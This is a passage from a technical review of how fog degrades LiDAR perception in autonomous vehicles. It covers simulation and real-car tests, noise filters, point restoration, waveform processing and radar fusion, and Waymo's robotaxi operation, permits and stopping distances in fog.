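This finding is best treated as a plausible hazard that no one has yet measured in real fog. Apollo also had a camera, and a car 8 metres away should be visible in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. Li, He and colleagues do not say why the camera failed to make up for the LiDAR, and they do not report rerunning these three cases in clear air. Apollo may also have trouble at close range in any weather. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports collisions in which Apollo failed to detect a nearby pedestrian, without naming fog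 as a cause.

Intermittent detections can disrupt driving even without causing a collision. In another case, at a visibility of 150 metres, Apollo repeatedly lost and regained a slower vehicle ahead. It replanned its path each time, eventually failed to reach the right-turn lane and had to take a detour. Unstable perception has also played a part in a real death. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected an obstacle in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. The review does not attribute these crashes to fog.

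### Synthetic fog in a real car

Most closed-loop testing still uses CARLA, where newer studies seldom have a car drive through fog that affects its LiDAR. *FogDrive* consists of recorded frames. *Safety2Drive* (2025) tests object detectors in fog but tests complete driving systems separately. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does evaluate driving with damaged LiDAR data. However, it simulates distance-dependent loss of returns and dust-like false returns as separate faults, whereas fog causes both at once.

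In the closest recent test, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a real Volkswagen Passat along a city street in clear air and altered its LiDAR data before it reached the driving software. The street had no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocked the lane. The software, Autoware Mini, finds objects by grouping neighbouring points and drawing a box around each group, without a neural network.

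The researchers had to simplify the fog model because the car needed each scan within 200 milliseconds, and two existing physical models took an average of 440 and 569 milliseconds per scan. Their simplified model takes less than 2 milliseconds. It keeps a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), deletes the rest and adds false points near the car.

With this fog, the car collided at all three strengths. On recorded scans, the same fog had left the software with 77% of its clear-air detections on average, and 52% at worst. The two slower, physical models had left it with 88% and 95%, so the simplified fog was much harsher. Lambertenghi and colleagues do not state the equivalent visibility, and they appear to have driven each setting only once. They also fixed the car's speed at 20 kilometres per hour, which ruled out slowing down, the simplest response to poor detection. The result shows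 that fog-like errors can lead this software into a collision on a real street, but not how dense real fog would have to be to do so.

The study's other LiDAR tests show more directly that open-loop scores are a weak predictor of driving. Randomly removing points from the point cloud left 74% of the detections on average, yet the car completed the route even at the strongest setting. One type of random noise left 94%, but at the strongest setting the car crashed a tenth of the way along the route. Across all the LiDAR tests, the loss of detections on recordings had a correlation of only 0.40 with failure in the simulated drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that detections of parked cars disappeared and reappeared from one scan to the next during the drives, and suspect that even brief gaps were enough to cause a collision. An average over many frames hides such gaps, because missing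 one car for two seconds lowers the score as much as missing twenty cars for a tenth of a second each.

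## Filtering noise, recovering weak returns and adding radar

Testing remedies also helps to show whether false points or missing points reduce a detector's accuracy more in fog. If false points do most of the harm, deleting them should restore much of the lost accuracy. Deletion will achieve little if the main problem is missing points, and a remedy then has to recover the object's weak return or get the information from another sensor.

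### The two-return filter

To filter out noise before running their clear-weather detectors on the foggy recordings, Hahner and colleagues compared the HDL-64E's strongest and last returns. They kept only the points that appeared in both sets, reasoning that the rest must be noise. The table gives the AP in real dense fog at moderate difficulty.

| Detector | Cars, unfiltered | Cars, filtered | Pedestrians, unfiltered | Pedestrians, filtered |
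|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.00 | 46.18 | 41.92 | 43.09 |
| PointRCNN | 45.03 | 45.25 | 38.38 | 40.16 |
| SECOND | 42.99 | 43.47 | 35.37 | 36.14 |
| Part-A² | 38.15 | 38.73 | 39.29 | 38.55 |
| PointPillars | 35.23 | 35.84 | 25.35 | 26.04 |

The car scores rose for all five detectors, but by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, whereas dense fog had lowered them by 31 to 39. Pedestrian scores rose by up to 1.8 points for four detectors and fell for Part-A². Removing noise apparently helps little when the points on the object are gone. In clear air, the filter changed the car scores by less than 0.2 points.

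The filter is an imperfect test of that idea because it leaves some noise and can delete real measurements. The next table shows what the filter does to three beams and what an ideal choice between the two returns would keep.

| What the beam meets | Strongest return | Last return | Filter keeps | Ideal choice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a higher peak than the fog | Car | Car | Car | Car |
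| Car with a lower peak than the fog | Fog | Car | Nothing | Car |
| Fog and open sky | Fog | Fog | Fog | Nothing |

On the second beam, the filter deletes both the fog point and the only measurement of the car. On the third, both returns come from the fog, so the noise stays. The filter can also delete real points in clear air, because a beam that clips a pole and continues to a wall produces two different returns that are both real.

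AP may also understate the filter's benefit. The labels cover only the view ahead, so removing noise beside the vehicle cannot raise the score. Autoware malfunctioned in simulated fog because it mistook noise for obstacles. A filter that barely changes AP might still keep such a system from stopping unnecessarily.

### Filters based on density and intensity

Most noise filters need only one return per beam. *Weather-Robust LiDAR Perception* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes rule-based filters that classify a point by its intensity, its distance and the density of the points around it. These filters are fast and easy to understand, but they can delete useful points.

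The risk is greatest for distant objects. Suppose a filter deletes every point with fewer than five neighbours within 20 centimetres, and the LiDAR's beams are 0.18 degrees apart horizontally and 0.35 degrees vertically. On a car 10 metres away, each point has more than 60 neighbours within that radius. At 40 metres, each point has only two, so the filter would delete the whole car even in clear air.

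Some filters, such as DSOR, avoid this by tolerating wider gaps between points at greater distances. Fog makes this correction less reliable, because a car that has lost nine tenths of its points has gaps about three times as wide as expected at its distance. DSOR was also designed for falling snow, which produces scattered points. Fog noise lies close to the sensor, where neighbouring beams are only a centimetre or two apart, so it can be denser than the points on a car.

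Filtering by intensity has a similar drawback. A last-return sensor can detect a car beyond the crossover distance, where the car's peak is lower than the fog's. An intensity threshold high enough to remove the fog would also remove the car, unless the sensor corrects its intensities for distance. Dark objects are at risk at closer range because their crossover distance is shorter.

A sensor could report how reliable each point is instead of deleting the doubtful ones. In *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs*, Goyal, Gutierrez-Barragan and colleagues (2025) give each point a probability, calculated as the photons counted at the peak divided by all the photons counted along that beam. They found that a simple cut-off removes real points along with the noise, because weak returns from real surfaces also have low probabilities. Their filter therefore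 adds up the probabilities of up to 64 points within 20 centimetres and divides the sum by 64, so a weak point is kept if the probabilities of its neighbours are high enough in total.

They also changed how a detector picks its keypoints. PV-RCNN repeatedly chooses the point farthest from those already chosen, which favours stray noise. Their version picks keypoints only from the more probable points but leaves the others in the cloud, where the network can still use them.

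Goyal and colleagues tested the method, partly with PV-RCNN, on weak returns in strong background light. That light produces false points at random distances, so few of them have close neighbours. A strong fog peak, however, would get a high probability and have many neighbours, so this filter might keep it.

### DenoiseCP-Net, a learned filter

A neural network can learn to recognise noise from examples instead of following a fixed rule. *DenoiseCP-Net* applies this to vehicles that share their LiDAR data, so that each can see objects hidden from it:

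1. Each vehicle divides its scan into voxels of 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres and notes which ones contain points.
2. A network of sparse 3D convolutions compares each occupied voxel with its surroundings at several scales and labels it as noise or not.
3. The vehicle deletes the voxels labelled as noise and sends the coordinates of the rest to vehicles within 70 metres.
4. A receiving vehicle merges them with its own data, and PV-RCNN++ places the boxes.

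The researchers trained and tested the system on OPV2V, a dataset of simulated traffic, to which they added fog. In their dense fog, the maximum viewing distance was 30 to 100 metres. Because the fog simulation moves the points, the researchers knew exactly which ones were false.

In dense fog, the network recognised 99.9% of the noise voxels and 97.2% of the real ones. Because real voxels far outnumber noise voxels, the published scores imply that about one in thirteen of the deleted voxels was real. The study does not break these losses down by object or distance.

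Removing the noise did not clearly improve detection. At an overlap threshold of 0.7, the AP for cars was 83.05 in clear air. In dense fog, it was 33.98 when the other vehicles sent their data with the noise and 33.11 when they removed the noise first. In light fog, the corresponding figures were 66.85 and 67.12.

The amount of data sent helps explain this. Vehicles send only the coordinates of occupied voxels, so the data rate is proportional to the number of those voxels. It averaged 14.4 megabits per second in clear air, 8.6 in dense fog, and 6.6 in dense fog after the filter removed the noise. Dense fog therefore removed about four times as many occupied voxels as it added. The filter reduced the load on the radio link by 23%, but it could not replace the missing voxels.

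This comparison used only simulated fog, and it probably understates what a filter could do for a single vehicle. The receiving vehicle's own scan kept its noise in both cases, and only the data from the other vehicles differed. The detector had also trained on foggy data, so it may already have learned to ignore noise.

### Restoring missing points

Sun and colleagues developed LTDNet, a network meant to restore distance measurements lost in fog. It unrolls the scan into an image whose pixels store distances, with 64 rows and 900 columns for a 64-channel sensor. The network compares each pixel with its neighbours and looks for patterns across the whole image, then predicts the distance each pixel would have had in clear weather. A last step estimates how plausible each predicted point is and removes those that seem to float in mid-air.

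The network learned this from pairs of scans, one clear and one with simulated rain, fog or snow. Training adjusted it to reduce the average difference between predicted and true distances. The network's output is an ordinary point cloud, so an existing detector can use it without retraining. Processing a scan takes about 40 milliseconds.

Sun and colleagues compared LTDNet with three noise filters, using detectors trained only on clear weather. The table gives the AP for vehicles within 80 metres in foggy scenes from the Seeing Through Fog recordings, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. CenterPoint detects objects by locating their centres.

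| Treatment of the point cloud | PV-RCNN | PointPillars | CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.74 | 31.14 | 39.26 |
| DSOR | 39.65 | 32.98 | 39.38 |
| 4DenoiseNet | 39.83 | 32.44 | 39.24 |
| 3D-UnOutDet | 40.21 | 32.61 | 39.82 |
| LTDNet | 44.01 | 37.19 | 45.39 |

The filters raised PV-RCNN's score by at most 0.5 points, while LTDNet raised it by 4.3. All four methods did about equally well on a measure that combines the share of noise removed with the share of real points kept. But LTDNet removed 61% to 81% of the geometric error relative to the clear-weather scan, depending on the weather and dataset, while the filters removed about 30%. LTDNet's higher detection scores therefore probably come from the points it restored.

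Noise still affects some detectors more than others. On RADIATE, a dataset recorded with a 32-channel LiDAR, the best filter raised PointPillars' score in fog by 2.6 points and LTDNet raised it by 3.9. PointPillars may be more sensitive to noise because it groups LiDAR points into vertical columns. Filtering also did harm in one foggy RADIATE scene, where DSOR deleted real points on a vehicle and PV-RCNN then missed the vehicle.

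It is unclear whether the fog in these detection tests was real. Sun and colleagues say they measured detection on real bad-weather recordings, but their results table uses the names of their synthetic datasets. Synthetic test fog would favour LTDNet, because it would come from the same simulation as the training data. Also, at least two of the three filters were designed for snow, so one designed for fog might have done better.

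Restored points are also guesses, based on the surrounding points and on what LTDNet has learned about typical scenes. It can complete the outline of a half-visible car, but if fog has removed every point on a pedestrian, the most likely clear-weather scene given the remaining points may be an empty road.

### Choosing among several echoes

When a sensor reports several returns, or echoes, per pulse, software can try to choose the one that came from a solid object, whereas the two-return filter discards returns that disagree.

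Ikeda and colleagues describe a method, published in 2026 by Kaito, Zheng and colleagues, for selecting the object's return from the echoes received in fog. Judging by the paper's title, *Enhancing lidar performance under fog with adaptive multi-echo and feature-based filtering*, the method also filters noise. An alternative is to pass all the echoes to the detector, as Man and colleagues did in 2021 with a LiDAR that reports several returns.

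Both approaches can use only echoes the sensor has reported. In the hardest car-park recordings by Ikeda and colleagues, even a perfect choice among the three strongest peaks would have missed the car on about two thirds of the rays.

### Reading the full waveform

The remaining returns may be present in the full waveform as bumps too small for the sensor to report. *Lidar Waveforms are Worth 40x128x33 Words* (Scheuble, Holzhüter et al., 2025) trains a neural network to find them. It uses a MicroVision MOVIA, a production car LiDAR that counts single photons, configured to output its waveforms.

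A conventional sensor processes each beam's waveform separately, so it has to ignore bumps that could be random noise. The new network processes all 5,120 beams of a frame together. It divides each waveform into 33 segments of about 2.5 metres and estimates whether each segment contains a solid surface and, if so, where. The network is a transformer, a design that learns which parts of its input to compare. It first compares the segments along each beam, which helps it recognise the broad hump of the fog, and then compares neighbouring beams. A faint bump at 40 metres could be noise, but it probably marks a real surface if the beams around it have bumps at the same distance.

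The network was trained only on simulated fog, created by weakening clear-air waveforms exponentially and adding a broad early peak and a small constant background. It was then tested in physical fog produced in a weather chamber, at visibilities of 50 and 80 metres. A high-precision laser scanner had measured the true position of every surface in clear air.

The conventional method in the comparison looked for up to four peaks and kept the last one, so it was already a simple form of echo selection. The comparison also included two earlier neural networks, by Lindell and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues. In the table, recall is the share of real surface points that a method found. Returns count as weak if their signal-to-noise ratio is below 2 and as strong if it is between 2 and 4. Maximum range is the distance up to which a method finds at least half of the weak points.

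| Method | Recall, all points | Recall, weak returns | Recall, strong returns | Maximum range in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, last peak | 36.6% | 23.1% | 94.2% | 28.8 m |
| Lindell and colleagues | 40.9% | 32.0% | 73.7% | 28.4 m |
| Peng and colleagues | 68.3% | 62.3% | 88.4% | 39.6 m |
| New network | 73.8% | 68.4% | 94.4% | 56.7 m |

The new network doubled the recall and nearly doubled the range. Almost all the improvement came from weak returns, since the conventional method already found 94% of the strong ones. The scores imply that about four fifths of the surface points in these scenes gave weak returns. Fog with a visibility of 80 metres lets through only 1.4% of the light on the round trip to a surface 56.7 metres away, yet the waveforms still contained enough signal to locate many surfaces.

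Finding more points is useful only if the method does not also report more false ones. The researchers checked this with the Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart two point clouds are and penalises both missing and false points. Peng and colleagues' network had a Chamfer distance of 2.33 metres, slightly worse than the conventional method's 2.20, because it reported so much backscatter. The new network's was 1.11 metres, but this rose to 2.31 metres without simulated fog in its training. Synthetic fog therefore helped much more here than for detectors that work on point clouds, probably because the waveform still contains the object's return and the network only has to learn to recognise it.

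Scheuble and colleagues also recorded the chamber with three other sensors, including an FMCW model. The table gives the error in measured distance.

| Sensor | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| MOVIA with the new network | 5.6 cm | 7.4 cm |
| Aeva Aeries II (FMCW) | 7.1 cm | 12.6 cm |
| Luminar Iris (pulsed) | 6.7 cm | 16.6 cm |
| Velodyne VLS-128 (pulsed) | 3.5 cm | 10.3 cm |

In fog, the FMCW sensor's error grew by a smaller factor than the errors of the two commercial pulsed sensors, but by more than the minimal amount Aeva's claim suggests. The comparison covers accuracy but not how many surfaces each sensor missed.

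This is strong evidence that sensors discard usable information in fog, but the method is not ready for use on a moving car. The fog test consisted of 13 frames. The sensor sent its waveforms through a debugging connection at about one frame every two seconds, so moving objects would have blurred. The network can process 68 frames a second, but a car's LiDAR lacks the computing power to run it, and sending waveforms to a separate computer requires a fast connection. The evaluation also scored individual points rather than detected objects, so the effect on a detector such as PV-RCNN has not been measured.

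### Combining LiDAR with radar

Radar can supply information that the LiDAR never received, because its millimetre waves pass through fog almost undiminished. Recent systems use 4D radar, which measures an object's height as well as the distance, horizontal direction and speed that older car radars measure. In K-Radar, Tong and colleagues found that the number of radar points on labelled objects stayed fairly stable across weather types and distances, unlike the number of LiDAR points.

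A fusion detector first sorts each sensor's points separately into voxels or columns and calculates features, which are lists of numbers that describe what each cell contains. It then combines the two sets of features. L4DR joins the features of LiDAR and radar columns that cover the same ground. 3D-LRF, developed by Chae, Kim and Yoon, collects radar features around each occupied LiDAR voxel and adjusts the radar's influence to suit the weather. This works well as long as there are LiDAR points for the radar features to attach to, but in dense fog the LiDAR may return no points from a car.

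REL, which Tong and colleagues published in 2026, uses the radar to create substitutes. For each occupied radar voxel at position p_R, a small network predicts a shift Δp and places a virtual LiDAR point at

p_V = p_R + Δp

The virtual point takes over the radar's features, with a similar learned correction. It then gathers information from the nearest real LiDAR points, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. Where a voxel contains both real and virtual points, REL blends their features as

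F = a·F_L + (1 − a)·F_V

where F_L describes the real points and F_V the virtual ones. The network calculates the weight a for each voxel, so it can rely more on the radar where the LiDAR data are poor. Unlike LTDNet's restored points, REL's virtual points start from a new measurement.

#### K-Radar, with real fog

The table gives the AP for sedans on K-Radar at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Fusion detector | 3D, normal weather | 3D, fog | Overhead, normal weather | Overhead, fog |
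|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFusion (2022) | 15.3 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| 3D-LRF (2024) | 45.3 | 51.8 | 72.3 | 86.6 |
| REL (2026) | 53.0 | 70.3 | 74.0 | 90.1 |

REL's 3D score of 70.3 in fog was 10.5 points higher than that of RTNH, the best LiDAR-only detector in the comparison. Its lead was larger in normal weather, at 13.2 points. 3D-LRF beat RTNH in normal weather but scored 8 points lower in fog. If radar were making up for LiDAR points lost to fog, it should have helped more in fog than in normal weather. K-Radar's fog seems to do little harm to LiDAR detectors, so these scores show that REL is a better detector in general, but not that radar makes up for the effects of fog.

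#### View-of-Delft, with added fog

View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset with both LiDAR and 4D radar, provides a more controlled test. Tong and colleagues followed the L4DR procedure of adding synthetic fog to the LiDAR data and leaving the radar data unchanged, so all versions contain the same scenes. The table gives the AP at moderate difficulty, with an overlap threshold of 0.5 for cars and 0.25 for pedestrians and cyclists.

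| Detector | Sensors | Cars, clear | Cars, 50 m visibility | Cars, 15 m | Pedestrians, 15 m | Cyclists, 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 73.5 | 51.4 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| RTNH | Radar | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 69.8 |
| 3D-LRF | Both | 74.9 | 56.0 | 20.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| L4DR | Both | 76.6 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| REL | Both | 77.2 | 64.4 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 76.4 |

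For cars, REL beat the LiDAR-only PointPillars by 3.7 points in clear air, 13 at a visibility of 50 metres and 41 at 15 metres. The clear-air lead roughly shows how much REL gains from other improvements, so most of its advantage in fog probably comes from the radar. Dense fog harmed PointPillars more than any other detector in the road recordings, so a stronger LiDAR-only detector might have narrowed the gap.

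At a visibility of 15 metres, radar alone did better than L4DR and 3D-LRF, even though both also had the radar data. The degraded LiDAR data evidently made their detections worse. Even REL was only 7 to 8 points ahead of radar alone, so LiDAR contributed little in such fog. Visibility that low is rare, and the result at 50 metres is more relevant to normal driving.

#### What radar misses

Radar captures much less detail than LiDAR. In clear air on View-of-Delft, radar alone scored 32 points lower than LiDAR alone for cars and 20 points lower for pedestrians, but only 9 points lower for cyclists.

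Radar is particularly weak at measuring height. When the comparison ignored height, RTNH's score in K-Radar's fog more than tripled with radar input but rose by only 40% with LiDAR input. Radar can therefore detect a car ahead and roughly locate it on the road, but it is much worse at determining how high the car's box should be. It can also miss people, as Kutila and colleagues' short-range radar did with the pedestrian dummy in the Cerema chamber.

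### Comparing the gains

The next table lists the results. The tests differ in their fog, objects and scoring, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | What it does | Fog | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-return filter | Removes false points | Real, on roads | AP 46.0 | AP 46.2 |
| DenoiseCP-Net | Removes false points from shared data | Simulated | AP 34.0 | AP 33.1 |
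| LTDNet | Removes false points and estimates missing ones | Unclear | AP 39.7 | AP 44.0 |
| Waveform network | Recovers weak returns | Real, in a chamber | Recall 36.6% | Recall 73.8% |
| REL | Adds radar | Added to LiDAR data, 50 m | AP 51.4 | AP 64.4 |

Methods that replace or add information gained much more than those that only delete points, which gained almost nothing. This supports the view that detectors lose accuracy in fog mainly because points on objects are missing. These tests hardly measure phantoms close to the vehicle, however, so a filter may make driving smoother even if it barely raises AP.

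The recordings by Ikeda and colleagues would allow a stricter comparison because they include labels for both the fog's returns and the object's on each ray. Researchers could remove all the noise from one copy and restore all the object's returns in another, both without error, then run the same detector on each. Comparing the two scores would show how much each kind of damage matters, regardless of how well any particular remedy works.

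A carmaker can add a noise filter or a radar to sensors already on sale, but it can read the waveform only if the LiDAR manufacturer makes it available.

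## Robotaxis in fog

Robotaxis that combine LiDAR, radar and cameras already drive through natural fog, notably in San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, runs the best-known service there. By January 2026 it was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week across four US states, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator.

### Waymo's account

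In an October 2025 blog post, *Creating an all-weather Driver*, Waymo wrote that its system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures". According to the post, the cars' three types of sensor complement each other in bad weather, and an automatic cleaning system with heating elements keeps them clear. Each car shares the weather data it gathers with the rest of the fleet. Waymo also has guidelines, based on local conditions, on when its cars may operate.

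Most of the post's detail is about snow, in which Waymo's cars had driven tens of thousands of miles. The post doesn't give the mileage in fog, the lowest visibility at which the cars can drive, or how much later they detect a pedestrian in fog than in clear air.

Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) explains that droplets can settle on the sensors themselves, a problem that the chamber tests and simulations of airborne fog mostly leave out. Waymo keeps the sensors clear with water-repellent films, shaped airflow, puffs of air and wipers. The post also describes a visibility of 500 metres as "very foggy". By the range formula, a LiDAR with a clear-air range of 120 metres still reaches 76 metres in such fog, compared with 26 metres when visibility is 50 metres. A car could therefore cope well in fog of this kind and still have serious trouble in the densest fog.

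Waymo's cars also measure fog. *What's in the forecast* (2022) describes a real-time visibility estimate that the company developed by combining data from the cars' ordinary sensors with readings from dedicated visibility instruments. Waymo compares the method to the laser instruments researchers use to study clouds and fog. If the cars' LiDAR contributes in the same way, the backscatter that interferes with object detection also helps the car estimate the fog's density. Waymo combines the estimates from many cars into a map, which it can use to track coastal fog as it moves in from the Pacific and clears later in the morning.

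### Five cars on San Aleso Avenue

At about 6 a.m. on 11 April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a residential street in San Francisco, holding up traffic for only minutes. They blocked the right lane of San Aleso Avenue as far as the pedestrian crossing, and one straddled the centre line, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's account in Highways News' *Driverless cars stop in San Francisco's fog*. Anchorage Daily News' *San Francisco is a postcard from a driverless car future* (2023) reported that the cars were empty. The drivers stuck behind them therefore had no one to ask to move.

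Waymo told Jalopnik in a statement that its cars had met "very dense fog and determined they should pull over temporarily" (*Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog*, 2023). The cars drove off by themselves as the fog began to clear. Waymo told Reuters that it was planning software updates to improve both "fog and parking performance" (Sriram, 2023, *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog*).

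This explanation describes a deliberate decision to wait but does not mention LiDAR or what triggered the decision. The cars' estimate of visibility may have fallen below a limit set by Waymo, in which case five cars running the same software in the same fog would have stopped at about the same time. Poor camera images, a shortened LiDAR range or droplets on the sensors could also have led them to stop. Fog noise mistaken for an obstacle, the error that halted Apollo at a simulated tunnel entrance, could have had the same effect. Bystanders could not have distinguished between these causes. Identifying the cause would require the cars' logs, with the point clouds, detected objects and estimated visibility.

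There appears to be no public report of a similar stoppage in fog from 2025 or 2026, although Waymo's service was much larger by then. The updates may have worked, Waymo may now keep its cars away from the densest fog, or stops of a few minutes may no longer be reported.

Many robotaxis can stop at once for reasons unrelated to their sensors. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars sent the company requests to confirm that it was safe to cross junctions with dead traffic lights. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo received more requests than it could handle, and the company eventually instructed the fleet to pull over.

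### Who decides when the fog is too thick

California uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a company designs its system to work, such as the roads, speeds and weather. In its first permit for paid rides, California DMV (2021), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, limited Waymo to light fog and to roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph (105 km/h). Its rival Cruise could also drive in light fog, but only at night and at up to 30 mph. By March 2025 Waymo's permit covered all fog and all speeds, while other companies still had narrower limits, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025):

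| Company | Type of permit | Fog | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Public service | All fog | All speeds |
| Nuro | Public service | Light to moderate | 25–35 mph |
| Mercedes-Benz | Public use on freeways, in daytime | All but heavy fog | 40 mph |
| Zoox | Driverless testing | "Light rain and fog" | 40–45 mph |

The list does not define light, moderate or heavy fog in metres of visibility. Companies specify their own operating conditions and certify that they have tested their vehicles and consider them safe, so a broad permit does not prove good performance in fog.

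Waymo's permit does not exclude fog, so the company decides when to stop driving in it. Waymo can restrict its cars at any time because of the weather, according to its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). The only weather the document rules out for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. California's 2026 rules also let the DMV impose weather and speed limits on an operator when public safety requires it, according to The Robot Report.

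The mildest response to fog is to slow down. Waymo's cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens, which the company says helps them respond to slower traffic around them. Waymo does not say how much they slow or whether their speed depends on how far the sensors can detect objects.

If conditions exceed the limits Waymo has set, the car should reach what California law calls a minimal risk condition, which in practice often means pulling over. Waymo says the car chooses a place based on free kerb space, other road users, its detailed map, parking rules and the risk of causing congestion. It can also request information from remote staff, who can view the scene through its cameras. In fog, however, the car has to find a place to park using sensors that the fog has degraded, and the remote staff have only the camera images to go on. Stopping as a precaution can also create a new hazard,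 as it did when a car stopped across the centre line on San Aleso Avenue.

Waymo can also suspend service across a whole region. It did so in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Five days later it paused rides again ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Neither suspension was for fog, but Waymo could presumably use the same procedure for it.

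Forecasts do not always give enough warning. In May 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck for about an hour. Waymo said the road flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert (Quartz, 2026). Fog can also form between weather stations, many of which are at airports, so the cars need to recognise it themselves.

### Can the car stop in time?

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 30 mph (48 km/h) in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. That speed is also the average speed limit in the crash reports that Wiacek (2026) analysed in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. The stopping distance is

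d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 13.4 metres per second, with an assumed reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, the car travels 7 metres before it brakes and 18 metres while braking. It needs 25 metres in total. A LiDAR with a clear-air range of 120 metres for a bright surface can detect that surface at 26 metres in this fog, so the car can just stop in time.

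A pedestrian in dark clothes is much harder to detect. The 120-metre range applies to a surface that reflects 80% of the light. LiDAR can detect a surface that reflects 5%, about as dark as the dummy's legs in the Cerema chamber, from only 30 metres in clear air and 13 metres in this fog. A car relying on LiDAR alone would hit the pedestrian at about 24 mph. To stop in time, it would have to drive no faster than about 21 mph.

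The same calculation gives the lowest visibility at which the car can stop for a bright surface. Setting the LiDAR's range equal to the stopping distance d gives

MOR ≈ 3d / ln(R_max / d)

where R_max is the range in clear air. The last column of the table uses an R_max of 270 metres, roughly the three football fields that Waymo gave in 2021 as the range of its whole sensor system.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Lowest visibility, R_max 120 m | Lowest visibility, R_max 270 m |
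|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 25 m | 47 m | 31 m |
| 45 mph | 51 m | 175 m | 90 m |
| 65 mph | 99 m | 1,540 m | 295 m |

On city streets, a robotaxi can compensate for a lot of fog by slowing down a little. At 65 mph, the shorter-range sensor has too little margin even in haze too thin to count as fog, and the longer-range one has too little range in fog that drivers regularly meet. Fog at freeway speeds is a less immediate problem for Waymo because it suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets in November 2026. *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) attributes the suspension to two traffic incidents that had prompted California regulators to step in.

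These figures are for LiDAR alone and are optimistic, because a detector needs more than one return to recognise an object. A robotaxi also has radar, which can detect a vehicle ahead well beyond the LiDAR's range in fog. Radar is less dependable for pedestrians, so they are the greater concern.

### What crash reports can show

Since 2021, companies have had to report certain automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) describes the weather field in these reports, but published analyses seldom count crashes in fog separately. Wiacek, who works at NHTSA, reviewed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 but did not break them down by weather.

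Even an exact count of crashes in fog would not show how dangerous fog is for these vehicles, because the reports do not include the distance driven. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 1,500 reported crashes happened in fog. If 1% of the driving took place in fog, about 15 crashes would be expected there if fog had no effect, so fog would have doubled the risk. If the share was 3%, 45 crashes would be expected, and the cars would have crashed at a lower rate in fog than elsewhere. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the reports can also be incomplete and that several may describe the same crash.

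In the 446 rear-end crashes that Wiacek reviewed, the automated vehicle was usually the one hit, and it struck another vehicle in only 12. This suggests that automated vehicles generally detect vehicles ahead well, but most of these crashes probably happened in clear air. If a robotaxi stops in fog and a human driver hits it from behind, the report will list a crash in fog even if the LiDAR worked perfectly. However, a phantom detection may have caused the stop.

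Crash data do not include harmless stops, such as when five cars blocked San Aleso Avenue, so the data are better suited to finding missed objects than phantoms. Waymo's cars estimate visibility as they drive, so the company could probably calculate how often they crash or stop unexpectedly per mile at each level of visibility. Those rates would still reflect the whole vehicle, including its radar and cameras. To isolate the LiDAR's effect, Waymo would have to replay the recorded drives with the fog noise removed and check whether the car still stopped.
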